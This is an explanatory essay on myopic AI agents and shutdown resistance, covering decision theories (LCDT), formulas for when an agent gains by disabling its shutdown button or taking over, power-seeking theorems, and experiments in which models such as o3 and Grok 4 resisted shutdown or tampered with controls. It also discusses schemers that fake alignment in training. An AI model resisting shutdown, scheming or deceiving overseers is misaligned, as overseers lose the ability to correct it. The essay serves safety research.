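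Redwood Research thinks this could plausibly happen without any communication, but is quite uncertain. A short-sighted AI might guess that whoever ends up in power will reward the past actions that helped. Or it might think it is already in a simulation run by a future AI that rewards such help.

Whether a late reward can influence an agent depends on what the agent wants. If it wants a high score for today's shift, no matter when someone records the score, then someone can reward it next year. But if it wants parcels sorted before five o'clock today, nothing that happens next year can affect how many were sorted by then. A deadline on the events themselves therefore rules out late rewards, but not rewards given before the deadline.

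Developers can make deals too. Redwood Research suggests giving these AIs most of what they want for as long as they appear to cooperate, so that outsiders have little to offer them. It doesn't expect this to work indefinitely as AIs become more capable. Developers could also train AIs to respond only to rewards the developers control. When one AI monitors another, developers could delete the records of the monitor's decisions so that nobody could easily reward it for them later.

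Being short-sighted also makes AIs less likely to help each other without getting anything in return. If a monitor's only goal is its own reward, it has no obvious reason to hide another copy's attempt to disable the shutdown button, though it would have one if both copies shared a long-term goal.

### Long-lived successors

A short-sighted agent can also cause long-term trouble by building other agents. It has no reason to make them short-sighted unless that helps it now. Suppose the sorting robot has an hour left in its shift and can build a helper that sorts as many parcels as it can either until the shift ends or forever. If both versions would sort the same number this hour, the robot will build whichever is quicker to make. That might be the one with no deadline, because adding a deadline could take a little extra work.

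The helper with no deadline has a strong incentive to protect its own shutdown button, but that incentive doesn't matter to the robot. The robot would object only if the helper spent part of this hour preparing for later, because the helper would sort fewer parcels this hour. This problem can arise without an unusual decision theory or a trading partner.

Long-term goals could also spread among copies of the same AI. Redwood Research argues that an AI with a long-term goal has a reason to spread it, whereas an AI that wants only its current reward has little reason to preserve its goal in future copies. If one copy acquired an ambitious goal during deployment, it might pass that goal to others through shared memory files or code. Redwood Research therefore recommends limiting communication between copies and continuing to audit their goals during deployment.

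### Deliberately limited decision theories

If sophisticated reasoning leads myopic agents to help their successors, designers could try to make agents that don't reason in this way. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls this a "dumb decision theory" and sets five requirements. The agent should:

1. always defect against copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma;
2. try to cheat on deals that rest on agents predicting each other's choices, and be unable to commit itself in advance;
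3. never reason about which of several possible agents it might be;
4. never pay in a counterfactual mugging;
5. never turn itself into an agent that breaks these rules, or build one.

Causal decision theory meets only some of the requirements. A causal decision theorist defects against its copies, breaks its promises when it benefits from doing so, and refuses to pay the mugger. But it may still be unsure which agent it is, and this uncertainty can lead it to cooperate, as in the examples of late shifts and simulations. The theory also violates the fifth requirement. Agents that keep their commitments do better in many situations, so a causal decision theorist that foresees such a situation has a reason to become such an agent.

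That last problem is less serious for an agent with γ = 0. Becoming trustworthy benefits the agent only if others respond to the change, and they would usually respond too late for it to care. An agent that cares about a whole episode has more time to benefit.

The ban on reasoning about identity may be the hardest to implement. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* pointed out that an agent that is certain who it is can also be certain that it is in a simulation. Designers would have to give the agent a much more specific belief, roughly that humans built it and that no other intelligence arranged for those humans to exist. The commenter doubted that anyone could yet control an AI's beliefs so precisely.

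### LCDT

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, by Evan Hubinger and Adam Shimi, proposes a more detailed theory called Lonely Causal Decision Theory (LCDT). An LCDT agent has a model of the world in which arrows run from causes to effects. When it considers an action, it cuts the last arrow on every path from that action to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions. It therefore chooses as though nothing it does will change what any agent decides. It makes these cuts only when choosing, so it can still learn how people respond to it.

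An LCDT robot would have no reason to tell its supervisor that the shutdown button was broken, because it would assume that nothing it said could change her decision. This assumption removes the incentive to deceive or persuade her, without anyone having to recognise deception.

Hubinger and Shimi illustrate this with an agent that doesn't know whether it is in training or deployment. Defecting in training earns 1 point and ends the game. Cooperating in training earns nothing but lets the agent continue to deployment, where defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns none. Suppose that there is one stage of each and the agent must defect with the same probability, q, in both. Its average score is

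q + 4q(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 5/8. (Hubinger and Shimi give one-third, which is the answer to an older puzzle with different payoffs.) An ordinary agent would therefore sometimes cooperate in training and then defect in deployment. An LCDT agent assumes that its action in training can't affect the overseer, so it thinks that its choice matters only in deployment. It always defects, and developers find out in training that they can't trust it.

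LCDT does less to stop physical tampering. A commenter observed that even if an agent assumes it can't change which of two buttons a person will press, it can still swap the wires behind them. Similarly, the sorting robot could disconnect the shutdown button while assuming that its supervisor would press it as planned. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the tampering, so overseers could catch it in training. The commenter worried that developers would train away only the kinds of tampering they noticed.

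The robot's reason to disconnect the button depends on what it assumes about its own later actions. If it expects to go on sorting, it will sort more parcels by keeping the power on. If it assumes it will do nothing after the current step, it has no reason to tamper with the button, but it also has no reason to start any task that takes several steps. Hubinger and Shimi accept that an LCDT agent could begin a long-term project, such as building a paperclip factory, if it expected its later self to continue.

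The theory also makes agents less useful. An LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door, and it is indifferent to a human overseer's approval, which MONA depends on. It also has to know which parts of its world are agents. If it models its supervisor as a mechanism, the theory doesn't stop it from deceiving her.

Another objection is that the agent's predictions become incoherent. If it burns a kite that someone is flying, it knows that the kite is gone but still expects the person to steer it. Hubinger accepted this incoherence because it arises only when the agent chooses an action and needn't affect what the agent learns. He and Shimi mainly want to use LCDT agents to simulate people, for example to predict the answers of a group of human advisers. An agent that acted directly in the world could make stranger mistakes. The commenter who raised the objection suggested that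 it might delete itself to free up disk space, because it would assume that its future output wouldn't change.

### What standard training rewards

Ordinary training might discourage cooperation with later selves without any special decision theory. Another commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argued that policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, reward defection in such cases. These methods strengthen actions that do well within their own episode. In the game with the +1 button, pressing earns one more point in the current episode whatever the previous agent did, so training strengthens pressing.

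The result could differ if developers selected whole agents by their scores over many episodes. Agents that never press would average 0 per episode, compared with about −9 for agents that always press, so this selection would favour agents that help their successors.

The commenter expected current methods to produce agents that don't cooperate in this way, as long as training includes similar enough situations, but was still concerned about simulation. An agent that behaves well in training because it thinks a simulator wants it to may score just as highly as one that never considers simulators, so training would do little to favour either.

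This kind of training also doesn't discourage ordinary trade. If another agent sorts ten parcels during the shift in return for the robot jamming a door, the robot's score goes up, and training will reinforce its decision to accept the trade.

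## Can manipulating the button pay within a short horizon?

Bargains with other agents and deals between past and future selves give a short-sighted agent indirect reasons to prevent a press of its shutdown button. It also has a direct reason, because a press would stop it from earning reward that it does care about. How strong this reason is depends on how patient the agent is, how likely a press is, and how much the agent must give up to prevent one.

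### The value of a disabled button

Suppose that an agent earns a reward of r at every step while it is running and nothing once it is off. After each step, there is a probability p that someone presses the button. If the agent disables the button, it earns r at every step forever, which is worth r/(1−γ). If it leaves the button alone, its chance of surviving from one step to the next is only 1−p. Each step of delay then multiplies a reward's value by γ(1−p) instead of γ, so the whole stream is worth r/(1−γ(1−p)). Disabling the button is worth the difference:

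r/(1−γ) − r/(1−γ+γp) = rγp / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γp))

For an agent that doesn't discount but stops caring after N steps, the same reasoning gives r × (N − (1−(1−p)ᴺ)/p). The table shows both results in multiples of r.

| Agent | 1% risk of a press per step | 10% risk per step | Certain press after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.83 | 4.74 | 9 |
| γ = 0.99 | 49.75 | 90.83 | 99 |
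| Deadline after 10 steps | 0.44 | 3.49 | 9 |
| Deadline after 100 steps | 36.6 | 90 | 99 |
| Deadline after 1,000 steps | 900 | 990 | 999 |

The sorting robot would have to give up one parcel to wedge the control-room door. If there is a 1% chance per minute that someone presses the button, the robot leaves the door alone at γ = 0.5 and also at γ = 0.9, though only narrowly. At γ = 0.99, it would give up nearly 50 parcels to wedge the door.

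The value rises so steeply because a longer horizon gives the agent more reward to lose and more occasions when it could lose it. When the risk is small, a horizon ten times as long therefore makes disabling the button up to a hundred times as valuable.

A discount factor also gives less protection than a deadline with the same nominal horizon. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is ten steps, but disabling the button is worth almost twice as much to the discounting agent as to an agent with a ten-step deadline. This is because the discounting agent still gives some weight to rewards after the tenth step, which are the ones a press is most likely to take away.

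The last column gives the most that each agent would sacrifice. At γ = 0.5, the entire future is worth one step's reward, so an agent that receives the same reward at every step would never give up more than that, even to avoid certain shutdown. This limit protects against elaborate schemes, but not against a method that takes only a tenth of a step.

### Saklakov's threshold

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, derives a similar condition for a more drastic act, in which an AI permanently removes human control. The AI does so if the sacrifice is smaller than

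C* = γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p))

in multiples of r. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this comes to 48.75, compared with 49.75 in the table. The difference is a matter of timing. Saklakov's AI earns nothing during the step in which it takes over, and C* counts only what it gives up on top of that.

At γ = 0.9 and the same risk, C* is slightly negative, so the AI wouldn't take over even if it lost only the one step. If it loses nothing more than that step, takeover becomes worthwhile at γ = 1/(1+√p), which is about 0.91 when p is 1%. The sorting robot starts to wedge the door at the same value, since it also loses one step's work.

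Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds, which matters a great deal for an impatient agent. If a failed attempt got the agent switched off at once, and the risk of a button press were otherwise 1% per step, an attempt with no other downside would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were at least about 50% at γ = 0.99, 91% at γ = 0.9 and 98% at γ = 0.5. An impatient agent needs better odds because it is unlikely to lose much to an ordinary press within its horizon, so an attempt risks nearly everything it cares about for a small gain.

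Many kinds of manipulation carry no such penalty. If the robot tells its supervisor a misleading story and she doesn't believe it, she may carry on as before. The chance of failure then only scales down the expected benefit. At γ = 0.9, a story with a 40% chance of working is worth 0.33r, which is enough to make it worth telling if it takes no time away from sorting.

### Postponing manipulation

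The risk of a press is rarely the same at every step. A supervisor might plan to switch the robot off at a known time, T steps from now. Disabling the button would then save every reward from that step onwards, which is worth

γᵀr/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.9, this is about 0.05r when the press is 50 steps away and 1.09r when it is 21 steps away. If disabling the button means giving up r, the robot won't disable it 50 steps ahead, but would rather disable it than be switched off once the press is at most 21 steps away. If the robot had to give up only a hundredth of r, it would prefer to disable the button once the press was at most 65 steps away.

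The robot does better to wait even longer. It loses one parcel no matter when it wedges the door, and it minds that loss less the later it comes. If it is sure the opportunity will remain, it should wedge the door at the last step before the press. It can already foresee this 50 steps before the press, and at that point it would give up about a twentieth of a parcel to keep the option open.

A test that offers an impatient agent the chance to disable its button long before anyone means to press it could be misleading. The agent might leave the button alone during the test and disable it later, when the supervisor is about to press it. If the risk of shutdown is constant, however, Saklakov shows that the agent should act immediately or not at all, because waiting exposes it to the risk without improving its position.

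A deadline can remove an agent's incentive to prevent a button press, but only if the press would come late enough. An undiscounted agent with 100 steps left gains nothing by preventing a press after the last step. It gains 50 steps' reward by preventing a press halfway through, and it would be just as willing to give up reward to do so at the start as just before the press.

### Large prizes and fast action

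Dalrymple gives the example of a laundry-folding robot that cares only about the next ten minutes. If taking over the world would take at least a day, the robot has no reason to begin. But if it could make itself safe from shutdown in two minutes, he thinks this might be worthwhile once the robot estimated the chance of an early shutdown at more than 20%.

The 20% comes from comparing two minutes of lost folding with the ten minutes a press could take away. That threshold is right if the press comes at the very start, or if a half-folded pile counts for nothing. If the press comes halfway through on average and the robot gets credit for what it has already folded, the chance of a press would have to be at least 40%. Either way, a robot with a ten-minute horizon can have good reason to spend its first two minutes on its own security.

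The examples so far assume a steady reward, which understates how much an impatient agent can gain from preventing a press. Suppose that the sorting robot has γ = 0.9 and that a delivery worth 10,000 parcels will arrive in 50 steps. After discounting, the delivery is worth about 52 parcels. At a 1% risk of a press per step, there is a 39% chance that someone will press the button before it arrives. Preventing a press is therefore worth about 20 parcels more than it would be without the delivery, so the robot wedges the door.

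Discounting reduces the value of a future reward, but it doesn't limit how large that reward can be. Developers could limit it by capping the reward available at each step. If the cap is M, the agent's whole future is worth at most γM/(1−γ). The cap only helps if it applies to the goal the agent has learned, and an agent that has learned to value parcels may want an unlimited number of them.

Making the robot less patient would greatly weaken its incentive to pursue distant prizes, but would weaken its incentive to pursue near ones much less. At γ = 0.5, a prize fifty steps away would have to be worth about a million billion parcels to match one parcel now, while a prize three steps away would have to be worth only eight.

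How much a horizon limits an agent also depends on how long its plans take. Suppose the sorting robot has a 100-minute shift, doesn't discount within it, and faces a 1% chance each minute that someone presses its button. If it does nothing about the button, it sorts 63 parcels on average. A barricade that takes 40 minutes to build leaves time for at most 60, so the robot doesn't build it. If it could build the same barricade in four minutes, it would sort more than 90 on average.

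Software can act much faster than this, and a persuasive message may take one step to write. A one-hour limit may rule out little for an agent that can write a thousand messages in that time. If developers fix γ per step instead, a faster agent looks less far ahead in clock time, but it can still carry out any plan that takes only a few steps.

### What the power-seeking theorems add

The formula assumes that the agent earns more by running than by being off. Developers can't be sure what goal training has instilled, so some researchers have tried to show that this holds for most goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) consider agents that act optimally in a world with a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number. They reassign these numbers to the states in every possible way and count how many reassignments favour one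 action over another.

They find that most reassignments of reward among states favour avoiding shutdown if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, which they treat as γ = 1. An agent that is off stays in one state forever, while a running agent can choose where to settle. If it can settle in any of nine other states and all ten rewards are different, being off has the highest reward in only one in ten reassignments.

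Below γ = 1, the agent also cares about what happens on the way. Suppose that the robot can switch off now, or walk through two stretches of corridor to either of two rooms and stay there. Being off, the two stretches and the two rooms make five states. Four have a reward of 1 and the other has 0, and there are five ways to place the zero:

- If it is on being off, the robot prefers to keep running.
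- If it is on either stretch of corridor, the robot prefers to switch off.
- If it is on either room, the robot goes to the other one and does equally well both ways.

For every γ between 0 and 1, two placements favour shutdown and one favours running. At γ = 1, the corridor does not affect the long-run average, so no placement strictly favours shutdown. The tendency to avoid shutdown can therefore disappear with any amount of discounting.

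Turner and colleagues prove some results for every γ. These apply when one set of options contains an exact copy of another, including the timing, and they acknowledge that few environments are so symmetrical. They define power as how well the agent could do on average across many reward functions, and show that an action which gains the agent power at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether seeking power also tends to be the best choice near γ = 1, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

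Saklakov cites this work as showing that almost all reward functions lead a misaligned AI to take over. The theorems show less than that, since "most" in them can mean a bare majority or even a tie. "Almost all" also doesn't fit the threshold in Saklakov's own model, where an AI with γ = 0.5 and a steady reward never takes over.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) makes the role of γ more precise. Its proof swaps the reward for being off with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. This works as long as the agent's discounted number of visits to that state is greater than 1. If n states qualify, at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the agent's training lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

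The discount factor determines how many states qualify. A state the agent can stay in must be within 1 step to qualify at γ = 0.5, 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps at γ = 0.99. With one such state at each distance, the share of goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown would be at least 50%, 96% and 99.8%, respectively.

These figures depend on Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that the reward for being off counts only once, however long the agent stays off, which favours staying on. Turner and colleagues count that reward at every step. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative and that nothing the agent can reach from the new situation appeared in its training.

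These shares predict behaviour only if training is equally likely to instil any of the goals that fit, which Thorstad denies. Thorstad makes a related objection to Turner's method in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). If someone assigns a higher value to helping an old lady across the street than to robbing her, swapping the two values gives the preferences of a robber. It doesn't follow that this person could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways to reassign the values so that the person prefers something wicked, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to be wicked.

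He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that agents will tend to go there. Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but then the danger has an easy remedy. They could instead reply that a sensible agent would see all of Dreamland as much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want.

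The second reply seems right, and it weakens any counting-based estimate of how likely agents are to resist shutdown. It doesn't affect the formula, which applies to any agent that earns more by running, however it came to have that goal. The theorems also don't show that a low γ is safe. Thornley's Third Theorem shows that even a slightly patient agent will sometimes make a sacrifice to influence the button, and an agent that can influence it without a sacrifice needs hardly any patience to do so.

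### Experiments on short tasks

Experiments show that language models can resist shutdown within a single short task. In their maths experiment, Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it avoided shutdown and answered later problems, which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 usually did.

Grok 4 responded least to an instruction to allow the shutdown. Thorstad reports that its rate of shutdown resistance was still 67% when told to shut down even if this interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

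Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro but measured compliance more strictly, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7% of runs with the original instructions and in 84% when the instructions warned it that a shutdown might come. In the remaining runs, it reasoned about finishing the problems or saving its answers. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, it complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500. All three still complied when the researchers said the machine would be wiped and the model replaced.

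In another version, the researchers kept the original instructions but asked for shutdown only after the task was complete. All three models always complied. This result is the most informative about horizons because, once the task is complete, an agent has something left to protect only if it has plans beyond that task. Episodic myopia predicts compliance, but a far-sighted model might also comply if it valued following instructions more than staying on, had no way to pursue its plans from inside a maths exercise, or recognised that it was being tested. Gemini's reasoning often included the possibility that the setup was a trick.

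A member of the original experiment's team later agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. One commenter on the Google DeepMind work found this worrying enough, because an AI with a different goal in every session could work out each time that shutdown would get in the way, and resist it without any lasting wish to survive. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that if the goals come from instructions, developers can put limits in the instructions too. That reply is persuasive for goals that come from the prompt, but not for those that come from training.

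ShutdownMod covers a wider range of tasks. Biyani and colleagues worded their requests to stop in six ways, and resistance was lowest in all three datasets when they said that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use the changes. This fits the idea that much of the resistance comes from unfinished work, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish.

The timing of the resistance is harder to interpret. If a model earned reward steadily through a task, it would have less reason to resist as the end approached. If the whole reward came at the end, an impatient model would have more reason, because the reward would be closer. The results follow neither pattern consistently:

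- On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, non-compliance rose from 0.3% early in the session to 1.2% near the end.
- On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9%.
- In sessions from real developers' work, it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%.

On Terminal-Bench 2, part of the variation came from models treating the request as suspicious, which happened more often early on. Not complying for this reason can look the same as not complying in order to keep working. In separate runs where the models could not check the request's signature, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5.

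Ignoring a shutdown request can also be the right response. Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read as part of their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none. A model that obeys every message telling it to stop would do well on most shutdown tests, but a stranger could easily switch it off.

These tests measure what a model does after a request arrives, and Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that persuaded its operator never to make the request would get a perfect score. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) come closer to testing prevention. They gave ten models seven short office tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In two of the tasks, the shortcut was to tamper with controls that would shut down a training run or a virtual machine.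 In others, it was to take another team's budget or use a colleague's account.

Across all tasks and conditions, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases. When the researchers blocked the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points, as one would expect of agents that weigh what they can gain within the task. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect, which suggests that they don't do this in any simple way.

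Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues label the behaviour without attributing a cause to it, and the same caution applies to all of these experiments. A model that values only the current task and a model that aims to run for years both have a reason to protect an unfinished task, so this behaviour can't show which kind of model is being tested. The models' explanations don't settle that question either.

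A more revealing test would let a model finish its task and then give it an easy way to prevent a later shutdown. Researchers could vary how far off the shutdown was, how much the model could achieve before and after it, and how much current reward the model had to give up to prevent it. A model that cares about nothing beyond the task should give up no reward, however much it could achieve later. An impatient model should give up less the further off the shutdown is, and researchers could estimate γ from how quickly that amount falls.

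## Does training on short episodes produce agents with short horizons?

Developers would have less need to test a model's horizon if they could be sure of giving it a short one. The obvious way to do this is to score the sorting robot at the end of each sixty-minute shift and never reward it for anything later. Whether this works depends on how long an action's consequences can continue to affect training, which may be longer than the developers intend. It also depends on which goal the robot acquires when several goals would earn the same score.

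### Two concepts of an episode

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), distinguishes two meanings of "episode". An "intuitive episode" is any natural-seeming unit that ends with a reward, such as the robot's shift. An "incentivized episode" is the span of time after an action that training actively pushes the model to care about, by penalising it for neglecting results within that span.

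Suppose training runs from 1 January to 1 July. It can't punish a model for neglecting what happens more than six months after an action, because no update to the model depends on that. Six months is therefore the longest the incentivized episode could be. It could be much shorter, but developers don't shorten it just by calling a short unit an episode. For example, a language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but training also adjusts how the model processes each token so that it predicts later ones better. Someone who called each token an episode would wrongly conclude that training never pushes the model to prepare for later tokens.

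Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a game in which an agent can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. He thinks simple policy-gradient methods don't push the agent to help its successor, because taking the point earns more that day.

He is less sure about an agent that can't tell whether its predecessor helped it. If the agent expects about 5 points and gets 10, training might strongly reinforce whatever it did that day, and high scores come on days after the predecessor helped. But the agent inherits those 10 points whichever action it takes, so on average they don't push a simple policy-gradient agent towards or away from helping. The only remaining influence is the extra point for not helping. Other kinds of training can have different effects.

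### A ten-minute goal and an endless one

Even if developers get the incentivized episode right, that only limits what training directly rewards. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. A model whose goal is to collect coins within the ten minutes earns the same reward as one whose goal is to collect them over all time, just as the two sorting robots got identical scores. Both goals are therefore in what Krakovna and Kramar call the training-compatible goal set, the goals consistent with the rewards in training. Since nothing after the tenth minute affects the updates, more training of the same kind won't distinguish between the two goals.

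Evolution provides a partial precedent. Natural selection has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have favoured creatures for their effects a trillion years ahead. Yet some people try to affect the very distant future, though most care far more about the next few decades. This shows that selection over short periods can produce an agent with long-term goals, but not how often it does.

A model would earn different rewards under the two goals only if it could give up coins now for coins after the ten minutes. A model with the endless goal would make that trade and score lower, so training would weaken that goal. The model can't make this trade when every episode starts afresh.

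Developers could deliberately give an agent chances to sacrifice reward in the current episode for a later benefit. For example, they could let a parcel-sorting robot spend a minute of its shift oiling a belt that only tomorrow's shift will use. A robot that cares about tomorrow would oil the belt and sort 59 parcels instead of 60, so training would discourage caring about tomorrow. This would work if the robot pursued its long-term goal openly, but not if it realised that oiling the belt would get its goal changed and sorted the sixtieth parcel to prevent that.

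### Routes to longer goals

Since both goals score equally well in training, another factor must determine which one the agent learns, and simplicity is one candidate. "Sort parcels" is a shorter instruction than "sort parcels until this shift ends", and training may favour goals that a network can represent simply. Carlsmith adds that a simpler goal might leave the model more capacity for the task, in which case the goal with no time limit would earn slightly more reward.

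The argument is suggestive at best, because a goal that is short in English needn't be simple inside a neural network. On the other side, a robot with an endless goal may use processing to think about later shifts, and that processing is wasted if it never changes what the robot does in the current one.

A model trained on short episodes might also acquire long horizons through imitation. Language models first learn to predict human writing, much of which comes from people who plan years ahead. A model that imitates an ambitious executive's reasoning may also pursue the executive's plans. Later training on short tasks might never remove this tendency if the imitated character does the tasks well. Even if the model has no long-term goal of its own, a convincing imitation of someone with a ten-year plan would object to being switched off in the second year.

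A long-term goal might also survive because it makes the agent score well. Suppose the robot has learned to care only about heavy parcels, and only in the current shift. It neglects the light ones and scores badly. Training could fix this by making it care about all parcels. But if the robot understands that it is in training, making it care about heavy parcels in every future shift would also raise its score. It would then sort everything for now, so that training doesn't change its goal and it can concentrate on heavy parcels later. The longer horizon would earn more reward than the short one, even though training only ever scores a single shift.

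Carlsmith calls an agent of this kind a schemer. Redwood Research gives a reason to doubt that training would keep it a schemer. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning because it seeks reward only as long as this serves its long-term goal. Training never uses that condition, so it might disappear and leave an agent that simply wants reward. The robot could also get a higher score by learning to want whatever the scorers want, with no concern for the future. How easily training can make each change to a real network is unknown.

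Developers may also lengthen the horizon deliberately. If a company immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to increase profits over several years, the model may earn the most reward by aiming at long-term profit. MONA's non-myopic approval also includes predicted results in an immediate score. Carlsmith doesn't count such predictions as part of the incentivized episode, but he warns that people could use short episodes to train agents with long horizons this way. Overall, he thinks training models to pursue long-term goals makes goals that reach beyond the episode more likely, whether developers use long episodes or short ones designed to produce long-term planning.

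### Krueger's experiment with selection across episodes

Training can also reward an agent for helping later episodes without the developers noticing. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether this happens when developers also select whole agents by their results.

Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. It doesn't see what that action was. Its rewards are:

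| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a whole point at the next step. The researchers set γ to 0, so an agent that behaved as intended would always defect. An agent failed the test if it cooperated more often than it defected.

With an ordinary policy-gradient method, the agents passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and compares them after a fixed number of steps. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With this addition, agents in large populations often failed, and frequent comparisons also made failure more common. The rewards and γ did not change.

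Part of the explanation is that the comparison covers a longer period than each agent plans for. An agent that cooperated just before the comparison has a higher reward when it happens. But cooperation also appeared when the researchers compared the agents after every step. They suggest this is because an agent that cooperates on one step probably cooperated on the step before. Constant cooperators earn 0 per step and constant defectors earn −0.5, so selection favours the cooperators even though each of them would have earned more on that step by defecting.

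To check the two explanations separately, Krueger and colleagues tested other training methods. When they replaced the selection step with a policy-gradient step that maximised reward over the whole interval, the agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, as the first explanation predicts. To test the second explanation, they used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no population. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and mostly takes the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time.

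That is surprising, because defecting always gives a higher reward at the current step. If the previous action were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent tends to repeat its actions. While it keeps defecting, it gets −0.5 at each step, so its estimate of the reward for defecting falls until cooperating looks better. While it keeps cooperating, it gets 0, except when it occasionally defects at random, which gives 0.5 and raises the estimate for defecting again. In the runs that failed, the two estimates stayed close together and the agent mostly cooperated. In the other runs, it settled on defecting.

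The same thing could happen with a shutdown button. A robot trained by Q-learning might sort more parcels in shifts that end with it jamming the control-room door, because it usually jammed the door in the previous shift too. It could then learn to jam the door, which protects its successor, without thinking about the successor at all.

Krueger and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which they call context swapping. They moved each agent to a different copy of the game at every step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent came next. Cooperation fell almost to its level under ordinary training, although with ten agents and comparisons at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

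The remedy didn't work in a more realistic simulation, in which a recommender system predicts which news articles people will click. Recommending an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and people who dislike what they see use the service less. The system can therefore become more accurate by making its users easier to predict. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the users' interests more and changed the mix of users sooner. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate systems couldn't benefit from changing their users.

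These experiments are strong evidence that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but weaker evidence about goals. The policy in the main prisoner's dilemma experiments was a single number, the probability of defecting, so the agent couldn't plan or want anything. A capable agent trained in the same way might come to care about later episodes, or it might only learn a habit of cooperating in situations like those in training. These two kinds of agent would behave very differently when they first encountered a shutdown button.

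This kind of selection also needs many agents and many rounds. Carlsmith imagines training 1,000 agents to play StarCraft, letting each play 100 games, and keeping the one that does best in the last game. This would create some pressure to sacrifice early games for the final one, but he expects it could be much weaker than the pressure from ordinary training. Researchers also select informally when they try several training methods and keep the best, but he considers this selection generally weak enough to ignore.

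### How long an agent thinks its episode is

A model might also learn to want the reward itself. In January 2026, Redwood Research analysed a family of such agents, which it calls fitness-seekers because they want whatever causes training or developers to keep their behaviour. Three types of fitness-seeker differ in their horizons.

One kind of agent wants a high reward for the current episode. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which needn't match a conversation or a task. If developers reward a model separately for confessing to cheating, the confession is its own episode. If they gave a single reward for the combined work of several conversations, those conversations would all be one episode.

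How far ahead this agent looks depends on how long it thinks its episode will last. If it expects a reward as soon as it finishes one small job, it has little time to take over anything. If it treats its whole deployment as one long episode, a takeover becomes much more plausible. For example, a sorting robot trained on sixty-minute shifts might conclude that its first real week of work is a single episode, and guard the control-room door until the week ends.

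Deployed models often receive no reward, so it isn't obvious what such an agent would want in deployment. Redwood Research thinks it may act as though it were still in training, under whatever training setup it considers most likely. It would then probably assume that episodes were as long as the ones it was trained on. That would keep its horizon short, but only while its deployment tasks were similar enough to its training tasks.

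The second agent wants a high return on its current action. The return is the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow an action, and policy-gradient methods use it to determine how strongly to reinforce that action. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an episode, and that reward is then the return on every action in the episode. So this agent looks ahead to the end of the episode, and it has the same reason as the first agent to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button before then. It looks ahead only one step if developers score each step separately, as MONA does.

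The third agent wants to be the model that does the work in deployment. It will give up reward now if a high reward would lead developers to replace it. Its horizon extends at least to the end of the deployment, so it has a reason to resist shutdown long after any training episode would have ended. Redwood Research distinguishes it from a schemer, which would typically care about its influence over decades, but thinks the third agent's horizon could lengthen. Once developers have approved it and stopped training it, it may have little more to gain in the near term, so a slight concern for its influence in later years could decide what it does.

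Redwood Research describes a test that can tell some of these agents apart. Developers honestly offer a model full control over its own training in an isolated container. An agent that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers won't deploy it afterwards, while an agent that wants to be deployed should refrain from doing so.

Taking the offer is good evidence that a model doesn't care much about what happens to it later. Developers learn less when a model declines, because both a schemer and a model that simply wanted to behave well would decline. A short-sighted model might also decline because it doesn't believe the offer.

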